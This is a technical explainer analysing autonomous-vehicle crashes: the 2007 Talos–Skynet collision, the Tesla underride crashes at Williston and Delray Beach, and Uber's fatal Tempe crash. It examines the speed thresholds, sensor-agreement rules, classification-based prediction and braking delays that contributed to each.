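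Talos turned towards Skynet even while braking. When the planner found no safe path, its emergency plan was to keep steering along the last safe path and brake as hard as possible. The planner also did not let the car cross the edge of the lane, although the road was one-way and there could have been no oncoming traffic. Fletcher and colleagues recommend that an emergency plan let the car leave its lane if that would avoid a collision.

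Both cars had only minor scrapes and finished the race. According to the joint study, Talos would have given way if Skynet had moved faster than 3 m/s, because its software would then have marked the space in front of Skynet as off-limits.

### Why Skynet stopped, reversed and drove off

Skynet made the opposite error and braked for an obstacle that didn't exist. Its software matched each measurement to a tracked object by sampling among the likely matches. A wrong match could create a phantom obstacle, which stayed on the map until enough evidence accumulated to delete it.

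The shape of the junction made this worse. Skynet's software drew each lane with straight edges between DARPA's GPS points. At the sharp turn onto the circuit, these edges cut off part of the real lane, and concrete barriers took up much of the rest. A slight error in the measured shape of a barrier could make the lane seem blocked. The narrow lane also forced Skynet to drive close to the barriers, and its sensors produced more false detections within 1.5 m of an obstacle. Skynet braked repeatedly at this corner during the race.

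Shortly before the collision, a wrong match put a phantom obstacle in the lane, and Skynet braked hard. The software deleted the phantom after about two seconds. By then, the planner had adjusted its limits to the phantom, and the adjustment lasted long enough for it to declare the lane blocked. This switched on a recovery mode, which relaxed the rules step by step:

1. Skynet reversed to try the turn from a better position.
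2. It drove forward again and ignored small obstacles. Small errors in the lidar measurements soon made the path seem blocked once more.
3. It stopped treating the edges of the lane as limits, but the concrete barriers still seemed to be in the way.
4. It waited. The team had prohibited a second reversal so that the car could not go back and forth forever. After several minutes without progress, the software would have reset its map.

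Talos was already coming round from behind when Skynet began this wait. Just as Talos pulled out to pass, a slight change in the measurements made the path seem clear, and Skynet drove off.

Two parts of Skynet's software ignored Talos. The part that chose manoeuvres considered only vehicles inside the lane as the software had drawn it, and Talos was outside. The part that planned the exact path considered only obstacles that restricted this path, and Talos was still to the side. The lidars on Skynet's sides scanned in a vertical plane, so they gave only a rough position for Talos and no speed. By the time the front lidars detected Talos, Skynet was between Talos on its left and barriers on its right, with no room to avoid Talos.

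Skynet switched to its recovery mode ten times during the race, and only one of these switches led to this crash. A later research summary, *Tightly Integrated Perception and Planning in Intelligent Robotics*, cites the race as evidence that driverless cars were brittle, because small errors in perception spread into planning and caused near misses and minor accidents.

### Other encounters with slow vehicles

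So many things went wrong in the Skynet collision that it is weak evidence about the speed threshold alone. A collision an hour and a half earlier is better evidence, because Talos was crossing an open area without lanes, so the lane-drawing bug can't explain what happened. Caroline, a car from the Technical University of Braunschweig, was stopped there and then drove slowly towards Talos.

Talos treated Caroline as a static obstacle that was in a slightly different place each time it planned a path. It kept steering further left to get around Caroline, which was pulling to its own right, toward the same side. Talos began an emergency stop only just before the two cars collided.

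In *Caroline*, Rauskolb and colleagues (2008) consider it unresolved which car caused the accident, partly because Caroline's detailed logs of it are missing. The impact bent the mounting of Caroline's front laser scanners, and DARPA removed the car from the race. Caroline's software could also mistake a stopped vehicle for a fixed obstacle. Earlier that day, Caroline had tried to drive around a car in a traffic jam and got stuck on a bank of earth.

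Talos handled faster vehicles better. An hour before the two cars collided, Caroline turned left across Talos's path. Talos detected the movement, predicted where Caroline was going and began an emergency stop, and DARPA then paused both cars.

Two encounters at junctions differed mainly in how quickly the other car set off. In each case Talos had given way to an approaching robot, which then stopped. Because the time to contact with a stopped car is infinite, Talos treated the junction as clear and started to cross, and the other robot started too. Team VictorTango's Odin accelerated quickly, and Talos detected the movement, braked and swerved out of the way. The Ben Franklin Racing Team's Ben crept forward, and Talos treated it as a static obstacle and continued turning across its front. Ben stopped, which prevented a collision.

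Leonard and colleagues report that Talos generally drove among human-driven cars without incident. Its assumption that anything slower than 3 m/s would stay put worked well enough for parked cars and ordinary traffic, but not for robots that hesitated, crept and stopped again. The team considered testing Talos in simulation against copies of itself, which might have revealed the problem, but decided against it for lack of time.

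### Recognising a vehicle that stands still

After the race, the MIT team took the data Talos had recorded and ran it through a program that explicitly recognises vehicles. The program found both Skynet and the chase car, but only in a fraction of the frames, and it also mistook trees and background clutter for vehicles. On a marked road, software can discard detections outside the lanes, but this junction had no lane markings. Even so, a few correct detections might have been enough to start tracking Skynet and put a buffer around it.

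The team had also tried Mobileye's camera system before the race. It tracked vehicles well on highways, where it viewed them from the front or rear, but it was not general enough for the tight bends, odd viewing angles and clutter of the Urban Challenge.

Even a perfect detector would not have shown that Skynet was about to move. Skynet was standing much like the parked cars Talos had to drive around in the qualifying rounds. Human drivers were more careful near stopped robots. Earlier in the race, a DARPA driver had mounted the kerb to avoid passing close in front of Skynet, even though DARPA had paused it and there was enough room on the road. Other drivers on the course had no one to make eye contact with, so they watched the robots' front wheels for signs of what the robots would do next.

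Several teams gave their software a "was moving" flag, a yes-or-no entry in an object's track that records whether the object has moved before. The flag keeps the software from treating a car waiting in a queue like a wall. Boss set its flag after an object had been moving for about 0.4 seconds and cleared it only after the object had stood still for about 10 seconds.

Boss's software did not explicitly classify vehicles either, but its test for current movement was more flexible than a fixed speed threshold. The software checked whether an object's estimated speed differed significantly from zero, given the uncertainty of the estimate, and also used direct evidence of movement from individual sensors.

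A flag like this might have helped Talos, since Skynet had driven forwards and backwards shortly before the crash. But the software could only have set the flag if it had detected one of those movements. With the limit at 3.0 m/s, it would have kept treating a car as static if the car never went faster than that in view of the lidar. The flag also would not help with a car that is parked when the sensors first detect it and then pulls out.

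### The full list of causes

Fletcher and colleagues name seven contributing factors, four in Talos and three in Skynet.

In Talos:

- The lane-drawing bug allowed it to pass the chase car.
- The software could not track slow-moving objects.
- It did not allow for the possibility that a stationary vehicle in traffic might start to move.
- It kept too strictly to the lane it was trying to enter.

In Skynet:

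- The software matched measurements to the wrong objects and so created phantom obstacles.
- It did not take account of a vehicle moving beside it in a junction.
- It drew the lane narrower than the lane really was.

The study treats only the lane-drawing bug as a simple mistake that better testing could have caught. It attributes the other six to difficult trade-offs in perception and planning. The bug was still decisive in this crash, because without it Talos would have stayed behind the chase car, but fixing it would not have prevented the collision with Caroline.

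### What a lower limit would have cost

To register Skynet as moving, the limit would have had to be below 1.5 m/s. If the team had chosen 1.0 m/s, a shift of less than 7 cm per measurement would have been enough for an object to count as moving. In the example of the wall behind a corner, the wall's centre seems to move at half of Talos's speed, so lowering the limit from 3.0 m/s to 1.0 m/s means the wall counts as moving when Talos drives at 2 m/s instead of 6 m/s. For the patch of wall behind the gap, the speed at which Talos would have to drive falls from 3 m/s to 1 m/s. Talos drove at up to 11 m/s in the race, so such phantoms could have appeared at almost any normal driving speed.

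Many of these phantoms would have done little harm. Leonard and colleagues note that those seen through gaps mostly moved parallel to Talos, so they had little effect on its path. The risk was probably greater at junctions, where Talos gave way to moving objects and could have waited for a wall it had mistaken for one.

The qualifying rounds give some idea of how much excessive caution slowed Talos. In a test of merging into traffic, Talos at first waited for a gap of 13 seconds and completed seven laps in 24 minutes. After the team reduced the gap to 9 seconds and let Talos plan its path while it waited, it completed ten laps in 12 minutes.

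The team had also tried a rule for slow vehicles. When an obstacle stood in the lane, the software treated the road beside it as closed for 10 seconds to determine whether it was a slow vehicle or a fixed object. On a curved street, a parked car that was hardly in the way triggered the rule, and Talos got stuck. It got stuck again in the next trial on that course, turned round to approach from the other side and ran out of time. The team removed the 10-second closure for the third trial, and Talos passed the parked cars without difficulty.

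False detections can also be dangerous. One phantom obstacle made Skynet brake hard, reverse in the junction and then set off unpredictably, all of which contributed to the crash.

The benefit of a lower limit is also uncertain. Skynet was standing still when Talos decided to pass it, so no limit above zero would have changed that decision. A lower limit would have had an effect only once Skynet was moving and its averaged speed had risen far enough. By then Talos was already alongside, and the off-limits area in front of such a slow car would have been short. A lower limit would have been more likely to help with Caroline, which drove towards Talos while Talos repeatedly changed its path.

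A speed threshold that varied with how long an object had been observed might have caught more slow vehicles without adding as many false detections as a lower fixed threshold. The software could have kept 3.0 m/s for quick decisions and accepted lower speeds for objects that had moved steadily for a second or more. The delay would matter less for slow vehicles because they leave more time to react. This rule would have filtered out single jumps, but not a long wall that comes into view steadily over several seconds.

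## A crossing truck that was not in the target set: Williston, 2016

Unlike MIT's team, carmakers kept classification in their emergency brakes, because a brake that responds only to recognised vehicles is less likely to stop the car unnecessarily. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a truck without braking, and the Tesla's driver died. The car's camera software recognised vehicles by comparing what it saw with a large collection of pictures of the rears of vehicles.

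Two US agencies investigated the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards and looks for defects. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations. They agreed on why the car had not braked but drew different conclusions.

### The crash

The truck was turning left across a four-lane highway. The Tesla approached from the opposite direction at 74 mph (119 km/h), 9 mph above the limit. Its driver was using Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering to keep the car in its lane. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed underneath, and the impact tore off the car's roof.

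The weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was high behind the car. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The Tesla gave no warning before the crash. Its driver's last action was to raise the cruising speed, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact.

An emergency brake would have had less time than the drivers, because the truck was not yet in the car's path for most of those 10 seconds. The car hit the truck about 14 m behind the truck's front bumper. If the truck was crossing at 5 m/s, its front entered the car's path about 2.8 seconds before impact, when the car was 92 m away. Braking at 7 m/s² from the car's speed of 33 m/s takes 78 m. An ideal brake could therefore have just stopped the car in time, and a slower one could have made the impact less severe.

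### What the camera and the radar could recognise

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed investigation PE16-007, describes the emergency braking system. Its camera used a Mobileye EyeQ3 chip, which classified targets with the help of a large set of rear views of vehicles. The side of a trailer was not a valid target in that set. A trailer's side has no rear window or pair of rear lights, and it is several times longer than it is tall.

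Tesla's engineers intended the radar to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car. Radar measures speed only along its line of sight. A truck crossing at a right angle has almost no speed in that direction, so the car closes on it about as fast as on a bridge or an overhead sign, and much faster than on a vehicle driving ahead.

The Loop's *Tesla considers two theories for autopilot crash* (2016) quotes a news report that Tesla was considering two explanations that July. Either both sensors had failed to detect the trailer, or the radar had detected it and the software had discarded the signal as a structure such as a bridge. The NTSB found no record that the system had identified the truck as a moving hazard or a stationary object, which is consistent with both explanations.

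The braking system could also respond to objects that the camera could not classify. In a statement published by Electrek, Tesla said that since January 2016 the car had braked for anything that interrupted the road surface in its path, if the radar signal matched. Tesla said this failed at Williston because the trailer had a "high, white side" and a radar signal much like an overhead sign's.

The trailer's height may have mattered because a camera can see the road underneath it. Suppose the camera is 1.3 m above a level road, and the trailer's lower edge is 1 m above the road and 50 m away. The line of sight just below that edge drops 0.3 m over that distance, so it meets the road 217 m from the car. Between the trailer's wheels, the camera would see unbroken road extending more than 160 m beyond the trailer.

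### The rule that both sensors must agree

Both routes to braking needed the radar as well as the camera. In simplified form:

```
if camera.vehicle_recognised and radar.match:
    brake
if cruise_control.on and camera.unknown_obstacle and radar.match:
    brake
```

Requiring two sensors to agree before the car brakes reduces false braking but increases missed braking. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of real hazards and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless objects, and the two sensors' errors are independent. Both sensors then detect 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of hazards, so the car misses 9.75%, almost twice as many as with one sensor. Both raise a false alarm for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless objects, a hundredth of the rate for one sensor.

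Requiring two sensors to agree can seem a worthwhile trade-off, because a car passes far more signs and bridges than real hazards. If it passes 10,000 harmless objects for each hazard, one sensor alone would cause 100 false stops per hazard, and requiring two to agree would reduce that to one.

But errors are often not independent, because the same situation can cause both sensors to fail. Suppose that 400 of every 10,000 hazards are crossing trucks, which both sensors always miss. Each sensor also misses 100 of the other 9,600 hazards, independently of the other sensor, so its overall miss rate is still 5%. Suppose also that 20 of every 10,000 harmless objects always trigger both sensors, while each sensor's remaining 80 false alarms are independent.

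| Rule | Missed hazards, independent errors | Missed hazards, shared errors | False braking, independent errors | False braking, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Both must agree | 975 | 599 | 1 | 21 |
| Either is enough | 25 | 401 | 199 | 179 |

*Invented figures, per 10,000 hazards and per 10,000 harmless objects.*

With shared errors, the agreement rule causes 21 false stops instead of one. It misses fewer hazards than before, because the two sensors now often miss the same ones. Braking when either sensor reports a hazard now misses 401 hazards, although it seemed nearly perfect with independent errors. All three rules miss all 400 crossing trucks. A different rule would have helped at Williston only if at least one sensor had detected the trailer and the software had not discarded the signal.

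### A learned classifier inside hand-made limits

Engineers chose the braking system's targets and wrote the rule that combined its sensors, but they had not set a minimum width or speed that the trailer failed to reach. The brake was meant for rear-end collisions, and the camera's training pictures were chosen to suit that purpose. The camera's classifier learned from those pictures, and more pictures of vehicle rears would probably not have taught it to recognise the side of a trailer.

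Rear-end collisions were a sensible place to start because they are common and the vehicle ahead usually stays in view from a predictable angle. NHTSA cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, that emergency braking would reduce such crashes by 40%.

Crossing traffic had also proved difficult to test. In 2011 the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research group of carmakers, completed an NHTSA-sponsored project on automatic braking. The partnership validated its tests for rear-end collisions but not those for crossing paths, left turns, oncoming vehicles, or poles and trees. No system responded reliably in the unvalidated tests, whatever its settings. A crossing target was in view only briefly before the impact, and the systems usually recognised it very late or not at all. The partnership also warned that braking for such targets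 could cause more false braking.

After the Williston crash, NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers whether this had changed. None said that the emergency brakes on its models up to 2016 were meant to respond to crossing vehicles. Mobileye said that in 2018 it would add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path.

### The track tests

NHTSA also tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track in Ohio between July and September 2016. The Tesla had one radar and one forward camera, and the Mercedes had three radars and a pair of cameras. *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300* (Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) describes five scenarios. The team ran most of them with the driver in control, with adaptive cruise control alone, and with cruise control and automatic steering together. The target in the crossing and turning tests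 was a foam car the size of a Smart ForTwo on a low robotic platform.

The table counts the runs that would have ended in a collision if the car had not braked.

| Scenario | Collisions avoided, Tesla | Collisions avoided, Mercedes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Slower car ahead | 33 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Car ahead brakes | 14 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Oncoming car turns left across the path | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
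| Car crosses from the left | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 |

Neither car braked automatically in any of the 28 turning and crossing runs. The Tesla gave no warnings, and the Mercedes gave four, three of them between 0.7 and 0.9 seconds before impact and the other 0.02 seconds before. These runs used a small foam car, which is a poor substitute for a trailer, and the test cars drove no faster than 35 mph (56 km/h). The results still support the carmakers' answers about crossing traffic in general, since a more elaborate set of sensors made little difference.

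The Tesla's braking was not fully consistent even for a car seen from behind. In one series, the Tesla and the target ahead of it both drove at 25 mph without cruise control until the target braked. The test team made four runs within 21 minutes. In two runs, clouds hid the sun, and the Tesla braked hard and hit the target at less than 5 mph. In the other two, the target cast a shadow to its right, the emergency brake did not engage, and the Tesla hit the target at 16 and 20 mph. The shadow may not have been the cause, because in another series the target cast a shadow in all three runs and the Tesla avoided hitting the target in two of them.

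### Whether this was a defect

NHTSA closed its investigation of 43,781 Teslas in January 2017 without finding a defect. It reasoned that the automatic brake was designed for rear-end collisions, that it performed as well as the industry's state of the art, and that it was not expected to handle crossing traffic. Autopilot also required the driver's full attention at all times. The agency added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

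The NTSB accepted that the system had not been designed to identify a crossing truck, but asked why the driver had been able to use Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic. The owner's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. The software did not enforce this limit. It treated the highway near Williston, which had junctions and private driveways, as a "preferred" road where Autopilot could drive at up to 90 mph.

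The NTSB listed the probable causes as the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash by letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

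NTSB therefore recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that NHTSA find a way to verify this. A target set that contains only rear views is much safer on a road without crossing traffic. A restriction would not make the emergency brake, which also operates when a person is driving, recognise a crossing trailer. But it would leave the driving to the person on roads where vehicles may cross.

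Tesla later rejected this reasoning, arguing that limits on design conditions do not apply to driver-assistance systems because the driver decides where to use them. It also argued that Autopilot is safe on both divided and undivided roads if the driver stays attentive. The NTSB objects that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods.

### What Tesla changed

In September 2016, Tesla announced a new version of Autopilot that could use radar as a primary sensor, without the camera having to confirm what the radar detected (Tesla, *Upgrading Autopilot*, 2016). Chief executive Elon Musk said Tesla had not done this earlier because it had not been confident that it could deal with the radar's false alarms (Rowe, *Elon Musk on Tesla's Autopilot 8.0*, 2016).

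Musk said the update would probably have prevented the death, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk Says Tesla’s New Autopilot Likely Would Have Prevented Death* (2016). Insurance Journal's *Tesla Introduces ‘Substantial Improvements’ to Autopilot* (2016) quotes the reasoning that the radar would have detected a large metal object across the road and, "knowing that there is no overhead road sign there", the car would have braked. This assumes that the radar received a usable signal from the trailer and that the software had reliable information about where signs were.

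The update also shortened the time before Autopilot warned an inattentive driver. After three warnings, it switched off automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

### The same pattern in Delray Beach

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a trailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The car was travelling at 69 mph (111 km/h) with Autopilot on, and the truck at about 11 mph. As at Williston, the car passed under the trailer and lost its roof. The driver of the car died. Neither the driver nor the car had braked, and the car had given no warning.

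NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that emergency braking still required the camera and the radar to agree. Tesla told investigators that the camera system had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and that its detections had never matched the radar data. Tesla also said that emergency braking was not meant for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed. The crash happened shortly before dawn, in poorer light than at Williston, but the trailer had working side lights and reflective tape along its lower edge.

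The road was again outside Autopilot's design conditions, with 34 side roads and driveways along five miles. The driver had switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before impact, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the car would have given its first warning after about 25 seconds without detecting hands.

This time NTSB also listed as contributing factors Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to its design conditions and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such restrictions. NHTSA had replied to the earlier recommendation that it had no plans to develop one. It said it would act if it found a trend of safety defects or a system that did not perform as designed, but the automatic braking at Williston had performed as designed.

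## Rules attached to categories: the Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the two Florida crashes, the camera and radar data had never matched on a target. Uber's car had far better sensors. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away, and tracked her until it hit her. But its software kept changing her category, and each category had its own rule for predicting where an object would go.

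The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added a roof lidar, eight radars, cameras and its own driving software. It drove itself on mapped routes at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), by day and by night. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* contains the technical findings, and its accident report HAR-19/03, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains the conclusions.

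### The rules behind the classifier

The software assigned each object to one of four categories: vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the category. In simplified form:

```
if category has changed:
    ignore all earlier positions
if category is vehicle or bicycle, in a traffic lane:
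    goal: follow the lane
if category is pedestrian, away from a crosswalk:
    no goal; extend the measured motion if the category persists
if category is other:
    no goal; assume the object stays where it is
```

These rules are reasonable for most traffic. A car in a lane nearly always follows it, so assigning the car that goal lets the software make a sensible prediction before it has many measurements. Most unknown objects near a road are stationary things like bins and bushes. The software therefore treated an "other" object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the self-driving car's path.

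The pedestrian rule would have been the most useful one in Tempe, but it never applied because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. According to the final NTSB analysis, it could identify pedestrians there but did not predict that they would cross the road. Another passage in the same report attributes the missing classification to the lack of a crosswalk, so the reason remains unclear.

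### From first detection to impact

Herzberg walked from the central reservation on the car's left towards the kerb on its right. The car was in the right-hand lane. The table is based on the log Uber gave investigators.

| Seconds from impact | Speed (mph) | Category | Prediction or action | Rule that decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted | None yet, as this was the first detection |
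| −5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stays where it is | "Other" objects have no goal |
| −4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays where it is | New category, so no earlier positions |
| −3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moves along the left lane | Vehicles follow their lane |
| −3.8 to −2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and moving along the left lane | Each change discards the earlier positions; the lane rule applies whenever "vehicle" persists |
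| −2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is | New category, so no earlier positions |
| −2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moves along the left lane | Bicycles follow their lane |
| −1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane; car plans to pass on the right | "Other" objects have no goal |
| −1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Moves along the car's own lane; passing is no longer possible | Bicycles follow their lane; the one-second delay begins |
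| −0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; car plans to slow down gradually | No hard braking if it can't prevent the collision |
| −0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel, which switches the system off | |
| +0.7 | 37 | | Operator brakes | |

For almost four seconds, the software alternated between two wrong predictions. When it changed Herzberg's category, it treated her as a stationary object. When the category stayed the same, the lane rule predicted that she would move along the left lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction put her in the car's lane, so the car didn't brake for her. The slight slowing recorded in the log was for a right turn planned at the next junction.

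At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. That would have worked for a stationary object, but 0.3 seconds later she was fully in the way. The software never predicted that she would cross, and the lane rule then placed her path in the car's lane only because she was already there.

The MIT team had a similar problem in 2007, when Talos lost track of a vehicle at a junction and treated it as a new arrival. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argues in *New NTSB report is out* (2019) that the lost positions mattered more than the wrong categories. He notes that all such systems misclassify objects, and that this does little harm if the software still detects something moving across the road.

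A rough calculation supports him. When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 3 m from the edge of the central reservation. By 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 m from that edge. She had covered 3 m in 1.7 seconds, or about 1.8 m/s. At that speed she would cover another 7 m before the car arrived, putting her 13 m from the edge and inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 m. A rule that ignored categories and extended her motion in a straight line could have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead, provided the sensors had measured her position accurately enough.

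The car was then 74 m away and travelling at 20 m/s. It could have stopped with a steady deceleration of

*a = v²/(2d) = 20²/(2 × 74) ≈ 2.7 m/s²*

which is well below emergency braking.

Stable categories would also have helped. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) cites the Tempe crash and proposes requirements that a computer can check against recorded drives. For example, an object must receive a category within a second of detection and keep it until it disappears. A looser version requires the correct category in at least four of every five pictures. Tests that score each picture separately can miss changes in category from one picture to the next. However, the requirement would not fix a prediction rule. If the software had consistently classified Herzberg as a bicycle, it would probably still have used the lane rule to predict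 that she would travel along the left lane.

### The one-second delay

A separate set of rules governed emergency braking. Uber's engineers capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and limited how fast it could build up to 5 m/s³, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Engineers call this rate of change jerk. The software classed a situation as an emergency if preventing a collision required exceeding either limit:

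```
if emergency:
    hold back braking for 1 second
    if still dangerous:
        if collision avoidable within both limits:
            brake, up to those limits
        else:
            sound alarm and slow down gradually
```

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". During it, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. No alarm sounded when the delay began.

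The final check could not normally succeed if the obstacle stayed in the car's path. Permitted braking that is too weak to prevent a collision now will also be too weak a second later, when the car is much closer. The car could therefore brake hard after the delay only if the situation had changed, for example because the obstacle had moved or the software had corrected its estimate.

The limits also determined how early the software had to recognise a hazard. From 45 mph, or 20.1 m/s, a car braking at a constant 7 m/s² needs

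*20.1²/(2 × 7) ≈ 29 m*

to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.4 seconds. If the braking builds up at only 5 m/s³, the stopping distance grows to about 42 m, or 2.1 seconds of travel. At that speed, any obstacle that the software recognised later than this, and that the car couldn't steer around, would count as an emergency and trigger the delay. The sensors had detected Herzberg 3.5 seconds before that point.

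Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for nothing. Templeton describes the same problem in other prototypes, whose sensors often report obstacles that don't exist. A car that brakes for all of them is unusable, so developers make the software less sensitive and rely on the operator to catch the real hazards it misses.

Uber's records list 37 crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The records do not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking, but they make concern about such braking understandable.

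The NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system under development. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. Templeton also questions why the alarm was delayed, since a false alarm is much less dangerous than false braking. He adds that the software treated Herzberg as a sudden hazard although it had been tracking her for more than four seconds.

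### What braking at 1.2 seconds could have achieved

The log makes it possible to estimate what the delay cost. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s). Averaging the logged speeds gives a remaining distance of about 22 m. If the car had immediately braked at 7 m/s², its speed on reaching Herzberg's position would have been

*√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 m/s*

or 18 mph. If the braking instead builds up from zero at *j* = 5 m/s³, the car's speed and the distance it has covered after *t* seconds are

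*v = 19.3 − jt²/2* and *x = 19.3t − jt³/6*

The car covers 22 m in about 1.22 seconds, before braking reaches its full strength, and is still travelling at 15.6 m/s.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None for the emergency, as happened | 39 mph (63 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 35 mph (56 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 24 mph (38 km/h) |
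| 7 m/s² at once | 18 mph (29 km/h) |
| 9 m/s² at once | Car stops about 1 m short |

*Calculated for a straight, level road, with no delay in the brakes and Herzberg's position unchanged.*

Removing the one-second delay alone would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up would still have kept it weak. The car was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for its turn. If the braking builds up from that rate instead of from zero, the impact speed is about 31 mph.

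Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 m/s². Stopping within 22 m required about 8.5 m/s², which was above the software's limit but within the car's ability. But brakes take time to respond, and a delay of only 0.1 seconds would have used up the spare metre or so.

A slower car would also have given Herzberg more time to get out of the way. If the car had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have arrived 0.4 seconds later, and she would have walked more than half a metre further. It might then have missed her or struck only the bicycle.

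By the end of the one-second delay, the car was less than 4 m from Herzberg. Even full braking at 7 m/s² would then have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph.

### The emergency brake that Uber switched off

Volvo had equipped the car with its own AEB, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists but switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

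Templeton notes that developers commonly disable the factory brake, because two independent systems would interfere with each other and the older one could hide faults in the new one. However, Uber's system lacked some abilities of the Volvo AEB it replaced, such as braking to make a crash less severe when it couldn't prevent one.

Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo also said the pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed at the time.

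A physical test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gives some independent support. On a closed course, Thatcham drove a standard XC90 of the same model year, at the same speed, towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. A simpler, mass-produced brake might therefore have prevented Herzberg's death, although a closed-course test doesn't measure how often the same brake would activate needlessly in traffic.

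### The operator

The system relied on the operator to watch the road during the one-second delay. She was looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, from about six seconds before the impact until one second before. Records from the streaming service show that a television programme was playing throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

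An attentive driver could have prevented the crash. It was dark, but street lights lit the road and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. It calculated that maximum braking within 1.9 seconds of leaving the last bend would have stopped the car in time. The 1.9-second limit is cautious because it assumes that braking had to begin 2.1 seconds before impact, the time a car needs to stop. A braking car covers less ground in that time than one at constant speed, so the stopping distance corresponds to only about 1.1 seconds of travel at a constant 44 mph.

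An earlier alarm from the emergency rules would probably have made little difference. The operator looked up about one second before the impact and turned the wheel almost a second later. An alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would have given her roughly 0.2 seconds more. She would have needed an alarm several seconds earlier to benefit from it, and the prediction rules made that impossible.

The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as a contributing factor and noted that drugs may have impaired her judgment. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

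### Uber's safety management

People tend to pay less attention to a machine the better it works, a tendency the NTSB calls automation complacency. The operator had driven the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. In autumn 2017, the company gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. Templeton argues that a colleague in the next seat would hardly have tolerated the operator watching a video.

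Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings. It had reason to expect operators to break its phone rules, because it had caught 18 of them doing so between April 2017 and February 2018 and dismissed nine.

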